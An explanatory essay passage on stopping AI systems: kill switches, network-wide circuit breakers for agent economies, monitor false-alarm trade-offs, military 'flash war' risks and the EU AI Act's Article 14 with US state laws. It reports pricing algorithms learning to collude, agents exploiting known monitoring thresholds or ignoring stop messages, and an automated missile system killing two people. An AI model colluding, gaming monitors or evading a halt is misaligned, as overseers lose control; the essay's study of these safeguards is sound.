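Electricity grids also shut off parts of themselves automatically, which can contain a failure or spread it. Protective switches disconnect an overloaded line before it is damaged, but the power it carried immediately shifts to other lines. Suppose three lines each carry 300 megawatts and can carry at most 400. If one disconnects, the other two have to carry 450 each, so they overload and disconnect too. On 14 August 2003, a chain of disconnections cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A software fault had silenced the alarms at an Ohio utility almost two hours before the failure spread, so the operators had time to act but did not know they needed to. To contain such failures, grids can automatically cut off some customers so that the rest keep their power. If an AI system controlled part of a grid, the safer kill switch would disconnect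 the AI rather than the lines, provided that people or simpler programs were ready to take over.

### Networks of AI agents

AI agents that buy supplies or book travel will increasingly deal with other agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns that these agents can get into feedback loops, in which each one's actions change what the others do next. Competition favours fast agents, which leaves the people supervising them less time to react.

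In one of their examples, which was harmless, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept responding to each other's prices in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. In a simplified version, one program always charges 27% more than its rival, and the rival always charges 0.2% less than the first. The price then rises by nearly 27% a round, and a $100 book passes $24 million in the 53rd round. People have more than seven weeks to notice if the programs change their prices once a day, but less than a minute if they change them once a second.

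Shopping agents could produce similar loops on a larger scale. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a small price cut by one seller might make many agents switch to that seller at once. The seller's response could then make them all move again.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require AI systems to pause their interactions, or return to earlier strategies, when behaviour passes set thresholds. For the most important systems, regulators could also limit the number of agents that interact, and control whether those agents update at the same time.

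However, thresholds for sudden changes would miss slower harm, just as a slow fall in a stock does not trigger LULD. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. A gradual rise in margins would not trigger a circuit breaker.

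*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes more detailed designs, in which automated overseers freeze a malfunctioning agent or quarantine a transaction. A second automated layer can hold accounts while it gathers evidence, and human experts review only the most difficult or important cases. This is closer to a kill switch than to a market halt, because other agents keep working.

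*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also proposes circuit breakers for the whole network. These would start with mild measures, such as higher transaction fees or a limit on how often an agent can send requests, and end with a pause in all non-essential activity. For example, a network that normally handles 1,000 transactions a minute might raise its fees at 5,000, restrict the busiest agents at 10,000 and pause non-essential activity at 50,000. The mild steps could slow a runaway loop while affecting other users little.

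A stock market can restart once buyers and sellers accept a price, but *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes resuming full operation only after a person or system has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This is better suited to correcting a fault, but the stop could last for hours. The longer it lasts, the more it matters which activities count as non-essential.

Stopping an agent also means stopping the work it has delegated. If an agent delegates a task to five others, and each of them delegates to five more, 31 agents are involved, and another round brings the total to 156. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore requires the network to keep track of delegated work and to be able to resume it safely if the interruption proves unwarranted.

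Both designs assume an authority that can make these rules binding. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, agents trade in a controlled environment, and each must register an identity linked to a legal owner before it may enter. According to *Virtual Agent Economies*, however, an unplanned network closely connected to the ordinary economy will probably develop by default. Companies could still stop their own agents in that network, but nobody could stop them all. The proposals are therefore more convincing for a marketplace run by one company, which can refuse entry to agents that ignore its stop messages.

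A pause may also do less for AI agents than for traders. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked large populations of language-model agents to recommend unfamiliar songs. Among agents that could see how many recommendations each song already had, choices snowballed, and the results were extreme, unpredictable and increasingly unrelated to the songs' appeal. The agents generally followed the crowd far more than people do and were less able to correct themselves.

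A reopening auction needs traders who think the last price was wrong. If every agent follows the others, the same rush could resume after the pause. The experiment was about recommending songs, which is very different from running infrastructure, but it suggests that hiding agents' choices from one another might work better than stopping them all for a few minutes.

The way agents are connected also affects how far an error spreads. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI, describes how one agent's error can become another's trusted input and grow. It cites research in which networks with a shared pool of information were the most vulnerable, while decentralised ones absorbed local errors before they spread. This supports putting circuit breakers between groups of agents, as software engineers do between programs, so that one group can be halted without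 stopping the rest.

No one appears to have published a test of these proposals in a working economy of agents. The closest evidence comes from Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market, where an automatic freeze outside the language model worked well, but that freeze had a share price to trigger it.

### What could replace price as the trigger?

A stock market has a single number that summarises what thousands of people think and how much money is at stake, but networks of AI agents have no equivalent. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests watching for a rapid increase in transactions, a group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a burst of newly created tools. Each of these could have an innocent explanation. For example, a tenfold jump in transactions might come from a runaway loop or from the first hour of a big sale.

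False alarms would matter more than they do on an exchange, because stopping may do more harm. A halt is worth having if

**chance that the alarm is real × damage prevented > harm done by stopping**

Suppose a monitor checks a network once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. That causes about 53 unnecessary halts a year. If it also catches ten real failures, only 16% of its halts are justified. Halting is then worthwhile only if catching a real failure prevents more than six times the harm a halt causes. That might easily be true of a marketplace for office supplies but not of a robotaxi fleet in rush-hour traffic.

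Better detectors would help, but they are still at an early stage. *CASPIAN* (2026), which proposes a way to detect attacks as they spread between agents, finds that existing methods mostly examine the outcome of an attack, unusual individual messages or a fixed map of which agents communicate with each other. Work on finding the agent responsible has mostly analysed records afterwards, which is useful for an investigation but too late to trigger a halt.

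Designers must also decide whether to tell agents the thresholds. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends withholding details of the monitoring so that agents cannot exploit them. Secrecy might also weaken any magnet effect, though it made no difference in Clapham's European study. However, an honest operator cannot prepare for a stop without knowing what causes one.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by limiting what each agent may do. It could cap an agent's spending at $500 a day or require a person's approval before the agent deletes any data. Such a limit works without a signal from the wider network and acts before the damage occurs, like the hard block that could have stopped Citigroup's mistaken basket. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a related control, which lets an agent connect only to tools and services on an approved list. But limits on single agents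 do little to prevent many small actions that are harmful only in combination.

### Who could halt a war?

Military systems are the clearest case in which no authority could impose a halt. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, fears a "flash war" in which opposing systems react to each other too fast for people to control. In an article republished by his think tank, CNAS (2018), he writes that regulators responded to flash crashes by installing circuit breakers, "but battlefields lack these fail-safes". According to the summary of his interview with Rodriguez for the podcast 80,000 Hours, people would have no way to call a timeout.

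The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law draws the opposite lesson from the same crash. It sees the circuit breakers for individual stocks as a promising model for military AI, because they interrupt machines that are making each other's behaviour worse.

The two views are easier to reconcile for kill switches than for halts. An army can install a switch to stop its own systems, which could prevent an accident from becoming an attack. But using it during a battle would leave the enemy's systems running, so commanders have a strong reason not to. On an exchange, nobody can gain by trading through a halt, because the exchange will not match their orders. Rival states could agree on a signal to pause, but each would have to trust the other to obey it, and they would need the signal in a crisis, when trust is lowest.

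Even when people can intervene, they may not. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. A longer delay might have helped them check, but it could have been fatal if the missile had been real.

The same distinction applies outside the military. A company can add a kill switch to its own AI without anyone else's agreement, but a halt across companies needs something like an exchange, with rules that every participant has accepted. People who see stock markets as a tested model therefore have a stronger case for copying their kill switches than their market-wide halts. The switch still has to leave the system it controls in a safe state.

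### What does the law require?

The most explicit requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the law classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or can use a "stop" button or similar procedure to bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* qualifies this with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers must also be able to spot malfunctions and remain aware that people tend to trust automated systems too much.

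The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

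Article 14 requires something closer to a kill switch than to a circuit breaker. It sets no deadline for stopping, whereas the kill switch that the EU requires of trading firms must work immediately. It also sets no automatic trigger and no procedure for restarting, and it gives nobody the power to stop several companies' systems together. Its reference to a "safe state" addresses the problem seen with robotaxis, but the article doesn't define the term.

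Much of the AI used in infrastructure will fall outside the rule. Under draft guidelines, a system used in infrastructure counts as high-risk only if it is intended for use as a safety component, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls "a narrow gateway" into the category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists AI that adjusts traffic lights to road conditions and AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as examples of high-risk systems.

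The Commission accepts that a malfunction in AI that forecasts imbalances on an electricity grid could mislead grid operators and market participants and affect the power supply. But it considers the link to the harm too indirect to justify a legal duty to be able to stop the system. This is a questionable place to draw the line, because failures spread through markets and grids by indirect links, such as many companies acting on the same bad forecast.

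In the United States, Montana considered a stop requirement but dropped it. An early version of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* would have required operators of critical infrastructure to be able to disable an AI system and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Operators would also have had to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause, and to test a plan every year for running the facility without the AI. Article 14 is vague on both of these points.

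Legislators removed the shutdown requirement by amendment, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The enacted law, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator may write after it starts using the system. A plan prepared under federal rules is enough to comply.

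Ohio is considering a similar law, *House Bill 392*, which would require risk management policies for critical infrastructure controlled by AI and limit other regulation of computing. By August 2026 it had cleared a committee, but the full House had not passed it. No law appears to require a circuit breaker for networks of AI agents.
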